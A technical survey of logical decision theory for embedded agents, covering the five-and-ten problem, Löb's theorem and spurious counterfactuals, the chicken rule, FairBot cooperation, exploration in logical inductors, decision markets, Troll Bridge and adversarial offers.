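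Every such system has a solution if the computations are continuous and the estimators' advice can be random. A computation is continuous if its output, to any given precision, depends on only finitely many of the estimators' programs. Its output can still jump when an estimate crosses a threshold. The proof treats the choice of advice rather like a game in which each estimator minimises its own error. Given the distributions of advice that all the estimators use, the distributions that minimise an estimator's error form a convex set. A fixed-point theorem like Kakutani's then gives a combination in which every estimator uses one of its best distributions.

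An estimator with random advice can handle the contrary computation, which outputs 1 if its own estimate is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If the advice makes the estimator output 0.499 half the time and 0.501 the other half, the computation's average output is 1/2. Both estimates are within 0.001 of that average, and finer advice would bring them closer. The random advice serves the same purpose as the coin toss in a reflective oracle.

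A second theorem does not require randomness in the advice. It covers finite systems in which a small change in the estimates changes the outputs only slightly, within a bound set by the theorem's conditions. It does not cover the contrary computation, because that computation's output jumps when the estimate reaches 1/2.

Given their advice, these estimators run in polynomial time, while the known algorithm for logical induction is far slower. But neither theorem gives a method for finding the advice, and an estimator that is accurate on average may be inaccurate on the particular question the agent faces. A logical inductor needs no advice, and its market includes every sentence about its own prices that its language can express, but an agent relying on it could not know when those prices had become good enough to use.

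## Agents that choose by proof, and how they can prove themselves into bad choices

An agent can also choose by proving what each option leads to instead of estimating it. If it has the source code of its world, it can look for proofs that taking $5 brings $5 and that taking $10 brings $10, and then take the $10. It uses no probabilities, so it does not have to guess when they have become reliable. But "I take the $10" is a statement about the agent's own output, and Löb's theorem makes some surprising statements about that output provable.

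### An agent that acts on theorems

Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The world is a program, world(), that takes no input and returns a utility. Somewhere in its code it calls another program, agent(), which returns an action. Both programs are deterministic, and the agent has the source code of both. It goes through every proof up to some maximum length, in a theory such as Peano arithmetic, and collects theorems of the form

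if agent() = *a*, then world() = *u*.

It then returns the action with the highest *u* it has found.

Like Emmy, who lives inside her environment, this agent has no function to feed its actions into. As *Controlling Constant Programs* points out, a program without inputs has only one output, so the agent has to infer how that output depends on its action. But nobody has to tell the agent where it is in the world. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program with different code, and can prove that both will return the same answer. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent can then prove that cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1, so it cooperates. Two copies of the reflective-oracle agent defected in the same game.

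Slepnev's agent is a proof-based version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent considers policies, which are rules that give an action for every possible observation. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility, given that its algorithm follows that policy.

Most of the theorems that Slepnev's agent collects have a false "if" part, because the agent will take only one of the actions. An "if P, then Q" statement is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Slepnev argued that this does no harm. The theorem that decides the agent's choice has a true "if" part, because the agent makes it true, so if the theory is sound, the agent gets the utility stated in the theorem. The agent also cannot underrate the other options. If it proved two different utilities for an option, it could prove that it will not take that option, and then prove that the option has any utility,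 including one higher than all the others. But the agent would then take the option, making its earlier conclusion false, and a sound theory cannot prove a falsehood.

This argument works only if the maximum proof length is long enough for the correct proofs and the steps that follow from them. Slepnev later objected, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, that a designer cannot determine the right length just by looking at the world program. A designer might therefore prefer an agent that acts on the first useful proof it finds.

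### The five-and-ten problem

An agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant analyse a program along these lines:

```
agent():
    for each proof of at most N characters:
        if it proves "(agent() = 5 implies world() = x) and
                      (agent() = 10 implies world() = y)"
           for some x greater than y:
            return 5
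    return 10

world():
    if agent() = 5:  return 5
    if agent() = 10: return 10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. If N is large enough, it always finds such a proof. Let S be the sentence "if agent() = 5, then world() = 5, and if agent() = 10, then world() = 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The agent finds that proof, or another one in favour of the $5, and returns 5.
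3. world() then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. Since the agent returns 5, "agent() = 10" is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 only trace what the two programs do, so the theory can prove "if S is provable, then S".
7. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves S.
8. The agent finds a proof in favour of the $5 and takes the $5.

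Every line is valid, and S is true. The second half of S is a spurious counterfactual, a provable statement of the form "if I did this, that would follow" that is true only because the agent does not do it. The agent leaves the $10 because it has proved that taking it would bring nothing, and that statement is true because the agent leaves the $10. Further thought does not help, since the agent's reasoning contains no mistake to find.

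*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the failure to a simpler case. An agent can drink a cup of coffee or do something disastrous. It does the disastrous thing if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks the coffee. A proof that it will do the disastrous thing would therefore make it do so, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and the agent does the disastrous thing. The five-and-ten agent in effect follows the same rule, because if it could prove that it will take the $5, it could also prove S, and so it would take the $5.

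Line 2 tacitly assumes that the proof is at most N characters long, the limit on what the agent reads. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't limit its length. If N is too small for any such proof, the agent finds none and takes the $10, so in this problem a little computing time is better than a lot. Justifying line 2 for large N requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

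### When the bad proof comes first

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program is slightly rigged, because it returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 when it does not. A fairer program would look for any proof of how much money both options yield, and take the option that yields more according to the first such proof it finds. If it checks shorter proofs first, it takes the $10, because the correct proof is short and only requires inspecting world().

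That success depends on the world being simple. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev considers a world that carries out a long calculation before paying the larger amount. The correct proof has to work through the whole calculation, but a spurious proof can avoid it by showing that the agent never takes the action that leads there. The spurious proof may therefore be much shorter, in which case an agent that checks short proofs first will choose the smaller amount. If the long calculation ends in a payment of 0 instead, the agent takes the right action, but still because of the spurious proof.

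In the main example in Slepnev's post, the world returns 5 if the agent takes action 1 and 10 if it takes action 2. The agent receives a proof from another program, Q, and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is the best available, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem itself. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1 after receiving Q's output, the world returns 5, and if it does anything else, the world returns at most 5". Q searches for a proof of X and outputs the first one it finds.

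If X is provable, Q finds a proof, and the agent checks it and takes action 1, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, so the agent receives a valid proof and takes the 5. X has to refer to the proof as "Q's output" because a proof can't contain a full copy of itself. Letting an agent act on any valid proof therefore gives control of the agent to whoever supplies the proofs.

An agent that relies on probabilities can fail in the same way. In the discussion under Slepnev's first post, one reader imagined a world that gives the agent 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent is 99% sure that "if I take action 1, I get 1" and equally sure that "if I take action 2, I get 5". It therefore takes action 2, which makes both statements true. A designer therefore can't detect these bad beliefs by penalising the agent for believing false statements.

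### What the agent has to know about its own search

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows which facts about the search make the failure possible. The agent can infer "the agent will act on that proof" from "there is a proof that the $10 brings 0" only if it knows that it would find this proof before any proof that gives the $10 a different value. This can't hold for every option at once, because the agent could then prove that it takes the $5 and, by the same argument, that it takes the $10.

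His agent has a halting oracle, so it can tell whether any given statement has a proof. For each action, it tries the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one for which there is a theorem that if it takes the action, it gets that utility. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. If the theory proves that the agent will not take an action, every utility has such a theorem, and the agent records whichever it tries first. Otherwise it records the action's true utility. The order of the utilities after the first doesn't affect the choice.

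Suppose the first utility the agent tries is 0 for taking the $10 and 5 for taking the $5. If the theory proved that the agent does not take the $10, the agent would record these utilities and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, the theory does prove this, so the agent takes the $5. Suppose instead that the agent tries 10 first for the $10. A proof that it does not take the $10 would then lead it to record 10 and take the $10, so a sound theory contains no such proof. The agent records the true utilities and takes the $10.

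A designer who already knew that the $10 was worth 10 would have little need for the agent. Benson-Tilsen proves that when the designer knows just the possible actions and utilities, the only search order that guarantees the best choice is one that tries the highest possible utility first for every action. If there is no highest utility, the agent starts with a made-up value above all of them. In effect, if the agent then finds a proof that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action.

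### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov had already proposed this as an explicit rule, now usually called the chicken rule. Slepnev's version with a halting oracle works as follows.

1. If the theory proves that agent() is not *a*, for some action *a*, return *a* at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action *a*, find a utility *u* such that the theory proves "if agent() = *a*, then world() = *u*".
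3. Return the action with the highest *u*.

In the five-and-ten problem, the theory can prove from the code of world() alone that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 10. Suppose it also proved that taking the $10 yields 0. Since world() cannot return both 10 and 0, the theory would then prove that the agent does not take the $10. But the first step would make the agent take the $10, so the theory would have proved a falsehood. A sound theory therefore proves only the correct utilities, so the first step is never triggered and the agent takes the $10.

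The rule limits what the agent can know about itself. If the theory is sound, it cannot rule out any of the agent's actions in advance, however simple the choice. Benson-Tilsen finds this self-sabotage unsatisfactory, and doubts that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. In the natural version, the agent takes any action that has probability 0. With the reflective probabilities of Christiano and his co-authors, this might only raise the action's probability from 0 to an infinitesimal.

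The second step may fail too. When the agent plays against a different program, there may be no theorem about the utility of some action, and Slepnev says he has no good solution for such games. The third step assumes that the agent can always tell which of two utilities is larger. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that this is possible for whole numbers and fractions but not for real numbers in general.

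No ordinary program can consult a halting oracle. Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* replaces the oracle with a second search. The agent first searches until it has proved a utility for each action. It then searches proofs of up to 10<sup>L</sup> characters, where L is the length of the longest proof from the first search, for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest utility from the first search.

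Suppose the first search found a spurious proof about the $10. The correct proof is very likely shorter than 10<sup>L</sup> characters, since L is at least the length of a statement that mentions the world's code. Together the two proofs give a fairly short proof that the agent does not take the $10. The second search would find that proof and make the agent take the $10, so the theory would have proved something false, which a sound theory cannot do. This protection fails when spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than correct ones. It also depends on how the programmer wrote the world's code, because two programs that return the same value can need proofs of very different lengths.

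### Settling for good enough

Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traced the problem to comparing options. An agent that wants only to reach some goal can act as soon as it proves "if I take this action, I reach the goal". It then takes that action, so the "if" part is true and the goal follows. The agent doesn't need to consider what would have happened if it had acted differently.

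If the goal is "at least $7", such an agent can act only on a proof about the $10, but if it is "at least $4", the agent may well take the $5. The designer has to know in advance how high to set the goal. Fallenstein also considers a compromise called the meliorizer, which takes a fallback action unless it proves that another action is better. Such a proof requires a statement about the fallback the agent is about to reject, so the spurious proof is possible again. The five-and-ten agent is a meliorizer with the $10 as its fallback.

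### Pointing to the agent in the world program

Another remedy is for the agent to consider what the world would return if a different program stood in its place, instead of what follows if agent() returns 10. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent number its decisions. For each action, the agent considers a copy of itself changed only to take that action at the current decision. It then chooses the action whose copy provably does best.

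A copy that simply outputs 10 at this point does so without first searching for proofs. Nothing the agent proves about its own choice can make "the copy outputs 10" false, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails. The agent can prove that one copy gets $5 and the other $10, and it takes the $10. It needs neither an oracle nor a chicken rule, and it can know in advance what it will do.

The objection is that this is ordinary causal intervention, in which you fix the action, leave everything else unchanged and see what follows. One reader of the proposal replied that it solves the problem by restoring the clean boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. Someone then has to decide which parts of the world program count as the agent, whereas the proof-searching agent was supposed to work that out for itself.

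There is more than one way to mark those parts. In the comments under *A model of UDT without proof limits*, a reader suggested rewriting world() as a function of the agent. Slepnev answered that many functions would fit. One such function ignores its input and runs the original code, so every action seems to bring the same result. Another might replace the agent but miss a slightly altered copy of it elsewhere in the program. In the prisoner's dilemma against an equivalent program, the agent would then treat the other player's move as fixed and defect. The other program returns the same answer, so each gets 1. Slepnev's original agent proves that the two moves are equal, so it cooperates and gets 2.

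Explicit pointers are therefore a good remedy when the world contains one agent in a known place, as in the five-and-ten problem. If the world also contains copies or predictors of the agent, the designer has to do the part of the work that the proofs were meant to do.

### Programs that prove each other cooperative

The same theorem can also produce a good outcome. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies games in which each player is a program that can read the other's source code. A program called FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. If there is one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

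Each of two FairBots therefore searches for a proof that the other cooperates. Mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation, since it seems possible that neither will ever find one. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first".

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot cooperates, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A.
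2. Therefore, if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each.
4. Therefore □(A and B) → (A and B), and the theory can prove this from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves "A and B".

Both programs find the proof they need and cooperate. Slepnev was the first to prove this, in an unpublished draft, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses essentially the same argument. The programs cooperate because FairBot is written to cooperate when it finds a proof. By the same reasoning, two programs that defected on finding a proof of the other's defection, and otherwise cooperated, would both defect. Similarly, the five-and-ten agent takes the $5 because it is written to do so when its proof search succeeds.

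If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. With the payoffs above, no opponent can therefore get more than 2 from FairBot. Two FairBots each get 2 from playing each other, so neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz named such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. His example was a program that cooperates only with opponents whose code is identical to its own, so an extra comment in one player's code ends the cooperation. FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages or, within limits, different theories.

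FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would bring it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

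The second proof needs a stronger theory. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. For the second proof, PrudentBot therefore uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it used the same theory for both proofs, it could not cooperate even with itself.

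### Cooperation with a limited search

These programs search through proofs of any length, so no computer could run them as defined. *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes a limited version, FairBot<sub>k</sub>, which searches proofs of at most *k* characters and defects if none of them proves that its opponent cooperates. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies of FairBot<sub>k</sub> would do against each other, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected both programs to find no proof and defect.

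Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement *p*(*k*) about a number *k*. Suppose the theory proves, for all *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. If *f* grows fast enough, the theory proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. In a proof system that can check its own proofs efficiently, *f* grows fast enough if it outgrows every multiple of the logarithm of *k*.

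Let *p*(*k*) be "FairBot<sub>k</sub> cooperates with its copy". A proof of *p*(*k*) with at most *k* characters would make FairBot<sub>k</sub> cooperate, so the theorem applies with *f*(*k*) = *k*. For large *k*, the proof is also short enough for the search to find. A single proof of fixed length covers every *k* above the threshold, and applying it to a particular *k* only requires writing that number down, which takes about as many characters as *k* has digits. If *k* is 10<sup>100</sup>, that is about a hundred characters, while the search allows 10<sup>100</sup>.

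The two programs can have different code. Critch calls a program fair if finding a proof that its opponent cooperates is enough to make it cooperate. The program's search limit must include an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other once both limits are large enough. The theorem does not give the threshold, though, and a program that tried every text of up to *k* characters would need a number of steps exponential in *k*.

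The bounded theorem also fills the gap in the derivation of the five-and-ten problem. For each limit N, if S had a proof of at most N characters, the agent would take the $5, which would make S true. So for every N above some threshold, S has a proof whose length grows only with the number of digits in N, and the agent finds a proof in favour of the $5 and takes the $5.

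## Expected utility of actions the agent never takes

An agent that chooses by probability can read the "if" in "if I take the $10" as conditioning. It keeps only the possibilities in which it takes the $10 and averages its utility over those. The rule is to take the action *a* with the highest

E(U | A = *a*),

where U is the agent's utility and A is the action it will in fact take. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, because it treats an action as evidence about what the world is like. The rule needs no proofs, so a spurious proof might seem to have nothing to act on. But the agent still needs a value for the action it will not take.

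### Dividing by zero

The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability 0, and every probability conditional on it is 0/0. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) avoids the ratio by giving its agent conditional probabilities directly, even for events of probability 0, so the designer sets the value of any action the agent never takes.

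Demski and Garrabrant also reject the remedy of leaving the agent slightly unsure what it will do. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right is evidence of damage, and a damaged agent does other foolish things, so the agent expects a terrible outcome if it goes right. It may keep going left for that reason alone, even if the right path is better.

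### A trader who never has to pay

Garrabrant showed that a logical inductor, whose prices no efficient trader can exploit, does not necessarily learn what each bill is worth, even if the agent faces the choice every day. Let utility be dollars divided by 10, so that the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. Each day the agent takes the $5 if the $5 has the higher conditional expected utility, and otherwise takes the $10.

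A condition share pays $1 if the agent takes the $10, and a payoff share pays U dollars if it does. Both pay nothing if it doesn't. The conditional expected utility of taking the $10 is the price of a payoff share divided by the price of a condition share.

1. One trader starts with nearly all the money in the market. It holds the condition share at 0.1 cents and the payoff share at 0.01 cents, so the $10 has a conditional expected utility of 0.1. It prices the $5 correctly, at 0.5.
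2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0.1 and takes the $5.
3. A rival who knows better has bought one payoff share and sold a tenth of a condition share. The two trades cancel in cost, and would have made 90 cents if the agent had taken the $10. Since it took the $5, both shares are worthless and the rival makes nothing.
4. The rich trader loses nothing on the $10, and its bets on the $5 were accurate. It has the same money the next day and does the same again.

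No trader makes unlimited profits, so the market satisfies the logical induction criterion while the agent takes the $5 every day. The theorem prover has to settle each day's choice before the trader bets again. If the prover is slower, the trick works on a sequence of days spaced further apart.

One reader objected that an inductor could easily prove that taking the $10 brings $10. If it had to respect such proofs, it would price the two shares equally and the agent would take the $10. This solves the example, but not cases where the agent cannot prove the payoff in time and has to learn it from experience. Another reader suggested adding rich traders who bet that every action has at least a small probability. Their bets would make the agent less sure of its choice, but the bad trader would still lose money only if the agent took the $10.

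Benson-Tilsen describes a scheme for training an inductor's counterfactual predictions on the actions the agent actually takes. He calls it a natural baseline and expects it to suffer from spurious counterfactuals too.

### When people bet on decisions

Economists know a version of this problem from decision markets. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines one as a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each action, plus a rule that turns the forecasts into a decision. If a firm always launches the product with the best forecast, nobody finds out whether the forecasts for the other products were right.

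*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's result that, in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can make money by getting a worse option chosen. This is worse than Garrabrant's result, in which the trader only breaks even.

The usual remedy is to give every action some chance of selection and divide the forecasters' scores by that chance. If the firm picks a product with probability 1%, it multiplies the scores for that product by 100. A forecaster's expected payoff is then the same as in a separate market for each action, so honest forecasts pay best. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the firm must then sometimes launch a product it expects to do badly. It proposes instead scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each action's consequences. This lets the firm always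 choose the best option, provided it can find such a proxy.

### Exploring on purpose

An agent can apply the same remedy to itself. Choose a small number ε, such as 0.01, and let the agent do the following each day:

1. If the probability that it takes the $5 is below ε, take the $5.
2. If the probability that it takes the $10 is below ε, take the $10.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected utility.

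While the rich trader keeps the market's estimate of the $10 too low, the agent takes the $10 exactly when its probability of doing so is below 1%. The statement that the agent takes the $10 is therefore another sentence about its own price, so its price settles near 1% and the agent takes the $10 on roughly one day in a hundred. On each of those days the rich trader loses 90 cents to its rivals for every payoff share it sold. In the long run the market values the $10 correctly, and the agent takes the $5 only about 1% of the time, earning about $9.95 a day on average.

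The agent does not need a source of randomness to explore, because no efficient trader can predict its exploration well enough to profit. The exploration must be unpredictable because a trader that could recognise the exploration days could price the $10 correctly on those days and at zero on all others. Demski and Garrabrant likewise point out that an agent that knows it is not about to explore can treat the present case as different and ignore what it learned from exploring.

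Some actions are too dangerous to try even once. An agent that presses a destructive button with probability 1% at each of 1,000 independent decisions has a 99.996% chance of pressing it at least once. In the discussion under *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant suggests that an agent with a source of randomness could simulate worlds in which the randomness came out differently. The agent could then learn from the simulated worlds in which it explored, while almost never exploring in its own. But this fails if the environment also learns from those worlds, since the environment might reward or punish the agent in one world for what it does in another.

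An agent that explores also learns only what happens when it acts unexpectedly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code, but may not foresee a random theft, or may not think a one-off theft worth punishing. Stealing therefore looks profitable when the agent explores, although an agent that stole as a policy would never get the job.

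In Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It receives the bill it takes, plus $100 times the inductor's probability that it takes the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would get $105 a day. But the probability is fixed before the agent acts and does not depend on whether today is an exploration day, so the $10 brings $5 more in every comparison. The agent learns to take the $10 and gets about $11 a day.

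### Exploring when the information is worth it

An agent can try an action when it expects to learn something useful, rather than exploring at a fixed rate. The agent in *Unintended Consequences* values an action by its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the information gained, assuming it will use that information as well as possible.

Suppose an agent faces the two bills every day, discounts each day by a factor of 0.9, and assigns a 10% probability to the $10 being genuine and otherwise worthless. All future days together count for 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 times as much as today. Always taking the $5 is worth 5 + 9 × 5 = 50. Trying the $10 once, and then taking whichever bill is better, is worth 1 + 9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5) = 50.5, so the agent tries it. If the agent assigned only a 1% probability to the $10 being genuine, trying it would be worth 45.55, which is less than 50. The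 agent would then never try the $10, so if the bill were genuine, it would never find out.

AIXI, an idealised agent that is not part of its world, also explores in this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that it explores only where it expects the results to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment. This avoids needless risks, but a sufficiently pessimistic agent may never try a good action.

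### A secret the agent cannot keep

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even when exploration causes no problems. Each day a bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit, but a powerful predictor does not. The agent takes a bill as before. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0.

The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1. This earns $5 half the time and $110 the other half, or $57.50 on average. But when the bit is 0, no bonus is available, so the agent prefers the $10. When the bit is 1, its choice doesn't affect what it would have done had the bit been 0, so it again prefers the $10. It therefore always takes the $10 and averages $10. Poker players face the same problem, because a player who bets heavily only on good hands reveals when they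 have one.

Before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit to the better policy. An updateless agent can do this by using the probabilities it had at the start to choose a policy. But a logical inductor has no suitable starting probabilities. Its early prices may be absurd, and its later ones come from a long process of trading rather than from conditioning fixed beliefs on new evidence. Garrabrant knew of no way to combine updateless choice with this kind of logical uncertainty.

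### Troll Bridge

Exploration and the chicken rule both make an agent take an action when it is too sure that it won't. Sam Eisenstat devised a problem in which this precaution leads to a bad choice. An agent can cross a bridge, for a utility of 10, or stay where it is, for a utility of 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent's utility is −10.

The argument rests on three premises:

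- The agent crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, and stays if it gives staying probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays if the two are equal.
- The agent is certain of everything its theory proves.
- The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0.

Let K be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10".

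1. Suppose K is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of K, so it cannot have crossed because crossing had the higher expected utility.
3. It must have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent's utility is −10.
5. So if K is provable, K is true, and the theory can prove this from the code of the agent and the troll.
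6. By Löb's theorem, K is provable. The agent values crossing at −10, and stays.

If the explosion reduced utility by only 0.000001, the same argument would apply, and the agent would still give up a gain of 10 to avoid it. The result also doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is that its theory is inconsistent, so the agent is not weighing a risk.

The problem first appeared, without a troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. In that version, action 1 yields a utility of 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that doing so yields 10. The post argues that we should trust the intuition that the bad outcome is not a real consequence of action 1.

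According to Demski, who wrote up the bridge story, an exploring agent with a logical inductor could stop crossing when it finds the proof, even after crossing safely for a long time and gaining 10 each time. He does not give the full derivation. The troll in this version also punishes crossings made to explore. A simple learner that does no logical reasoning can avoid this if it starts out optimistic, because it crosses in expectation of a good result and the troll does not punish it.

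### Is the agent wrong to stay?

One reader defended the agent's refusal to cross. An agent that acts only on proofs would cross only after proving that crossing is safe, which would amount to proving its own theory consistent. A consistent theory of this kind cannot do that, so crossing really would be a sign of inconsistency. Demski accepts that refusing to cross is understandable for such an agent, but an agent with probabilities should be able to judge that its theory is very probably consistent and risk crossing.

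Another reader argued that an observer who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge may well conclude that its reasoning has broken down, but that the agent should not use that conclusion to decide whether to step. Demski agreed, and compared the mistake to that of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, and that bad players would bungle the next moves, so the sacrifice would fail.

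A third suggestion was to let the agent stop thinking when a line of thought looks harmful. But the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its estimates of everything else were still poor.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes that the agent keep separate estimates of what would happen if it crossed, without calculating them from its conditional probabilities. A proof of K would then not have to lower the estimate for crossing. The agent might still cross because crossing looks best, so step 2 fails and Löb's theorem does not apply.

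However, the post also argues that a bookmaker can make a sure profit from an agent whose counterfactual estimates differ from its conditional ones. It therefore proposes that the two should agree in real situations but may differ inside a supposition, such as the first line of the argument. A new kind of conditional bet might allow this. The bet would be refunded if the agent does not take the action, and its price would not have to change in response to a proof that the action leads to disaster. The post does not construct such a system, and it suggests that any guarantee of learning would require assuming that the world contains no irreversible traps.

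### Estimating every action, taken or not

Kosoy's optimal estimators allow a causal version of the choice. The designer supplies a function that takes a situation and an action, computes what the other players do, and returns the agent's utility. The estimator has to predict this function's output on questions in which every action is equally common, whatever the agent prefers, so its estimates for actions the agent never takes count as much towards its accuracy as its estimates for any others.

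Kosoy proves that an agent which takes the action with the highest estimated utility does nearly as well, on average, as any other polynomial-time method of choosing. For any such method, the average estimate for the chosen actions must be close to their average true utility, because otherwise a fast program could correct the bias and make more accurate estimates. Since the agent's choices have the highest estimates, if the average error is at most 0.01 both for its choices and for another method's, its average utility is at most 0.02 lower than the other method's.

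When several such agents play a game, each needs estimates of the others. The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium among players with limited computing power, in which no player could gain noticeably by switching to a strategy that uses somewhat less computing time than its own allowance. This result relies on randomness, because an agent that always takes the action with the higher estimated utility can switch abruptly when two estimates cross. The general existence theorem therefore uses estimators that receive random advice.

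Kosoy also considers agents that choose each action with probability proportional to 2<sup>*u*/T</sup>, where *u* is its estimated utility and T is a "temperature". With T = 0.1, an agent choosing between utilities of 1 and 0.5 chooses the better one 32 times as often. A slight change in the estimates changes its behaviour only slightly, so the advice can be deterministic if the temperature does not fall too fast. The drawback is that the agent takes the $5 about 3% of the time.

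Randomness can also turn conditioning into causal choice. As Garrabrant observed in the discussion under *Decision Theory*, an agent can condition on a private random bit having forced its action. If the bit affects nothing else, this is the same as changing the action from outside. But suppose two copies of the agent each choose a bill, and both get nothing if they choose differently. If both normally take the $5, a private bit that switches one of them to the $10 leaves both with nothing. Conditioning in this way therefore favours the $5, although both copies would do better if they both took the $10.

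Partly to handle such cases, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) returns to conditional probabilities. Its agents treat their own actions as evidence about which universe they inhabit, which allows forms of cooperation that causal choice rules out. The paper also gives the practical reason that today's large predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow causal interventions. An agent built on such a model still needs estimates for actions it rarely takes, and a model trained on the agent's own behaviour will have few examples of them in its training data.

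## Options whose payoff depends on what the agent chooses

In some problems, the value of an option depends on which option the agent chooses. Suppose an agent can choose *a*<sub>0</sub>, which always has a payoff of 1/2, or *a*<sub>1</sub>, which has a payoff of 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses *a*<sub>0</sub>, and 0 otherwise. Oesterheld and colleagues call this problem the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

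### No agent can know the values and take the better option

Suppose a deterministic agent knows what both options pay and always takes the one that pays more.

- If it takes *a*<sub>0</sub>, then *a*<sub>1</sub> pays 1. The agent knows this, and 1 is more than 1/2, so it takes *a*<sub>1</sub>.
- If it takes *a*<sub>1</sub>, then *a*<sub>1</sub> pays 0. The agent knows this too, so it takes *a*<sub>0</sub>.

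Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent exists. Since a logically omniscient agent would know both values, no choice here is consistent with standard Bayesian decision theory.

In the proof, *a*<sub>1</sub> is worth 1 while the agent takes *a*<sub>0</sub>, but no deterministic agent gets that 1, because *a*<sub>1</sub> yields 0 whenever the agent takes it. A deterministic agent can get at most 1/2, and to do so it must take *a*<sub>0</sub> while *a*<sub>1</sub> is worth twice as much.

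The offer is a simplified version of one in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) that makes an agent lose money voluntarily. In the paper, a buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. The box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so buying loses 25 cents on average.

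Causal decision theory nevertheless recommends buying. The prediction has already been made, and at least one box is full whatever the prediction was. The buyer must therefore give at least one of the boxes a 1/2 chance or more of being full, so it values that box at $1.50 or more. If the seller offers a day earlier to cancel the sale for 20 cents, a causal buyer pays, because it foresees that it will otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. It could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

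### What a coin is worth

As a defence, the buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she sees the buyer toss one. Still, many agents have access to randomness, and it changes the simplified offer.

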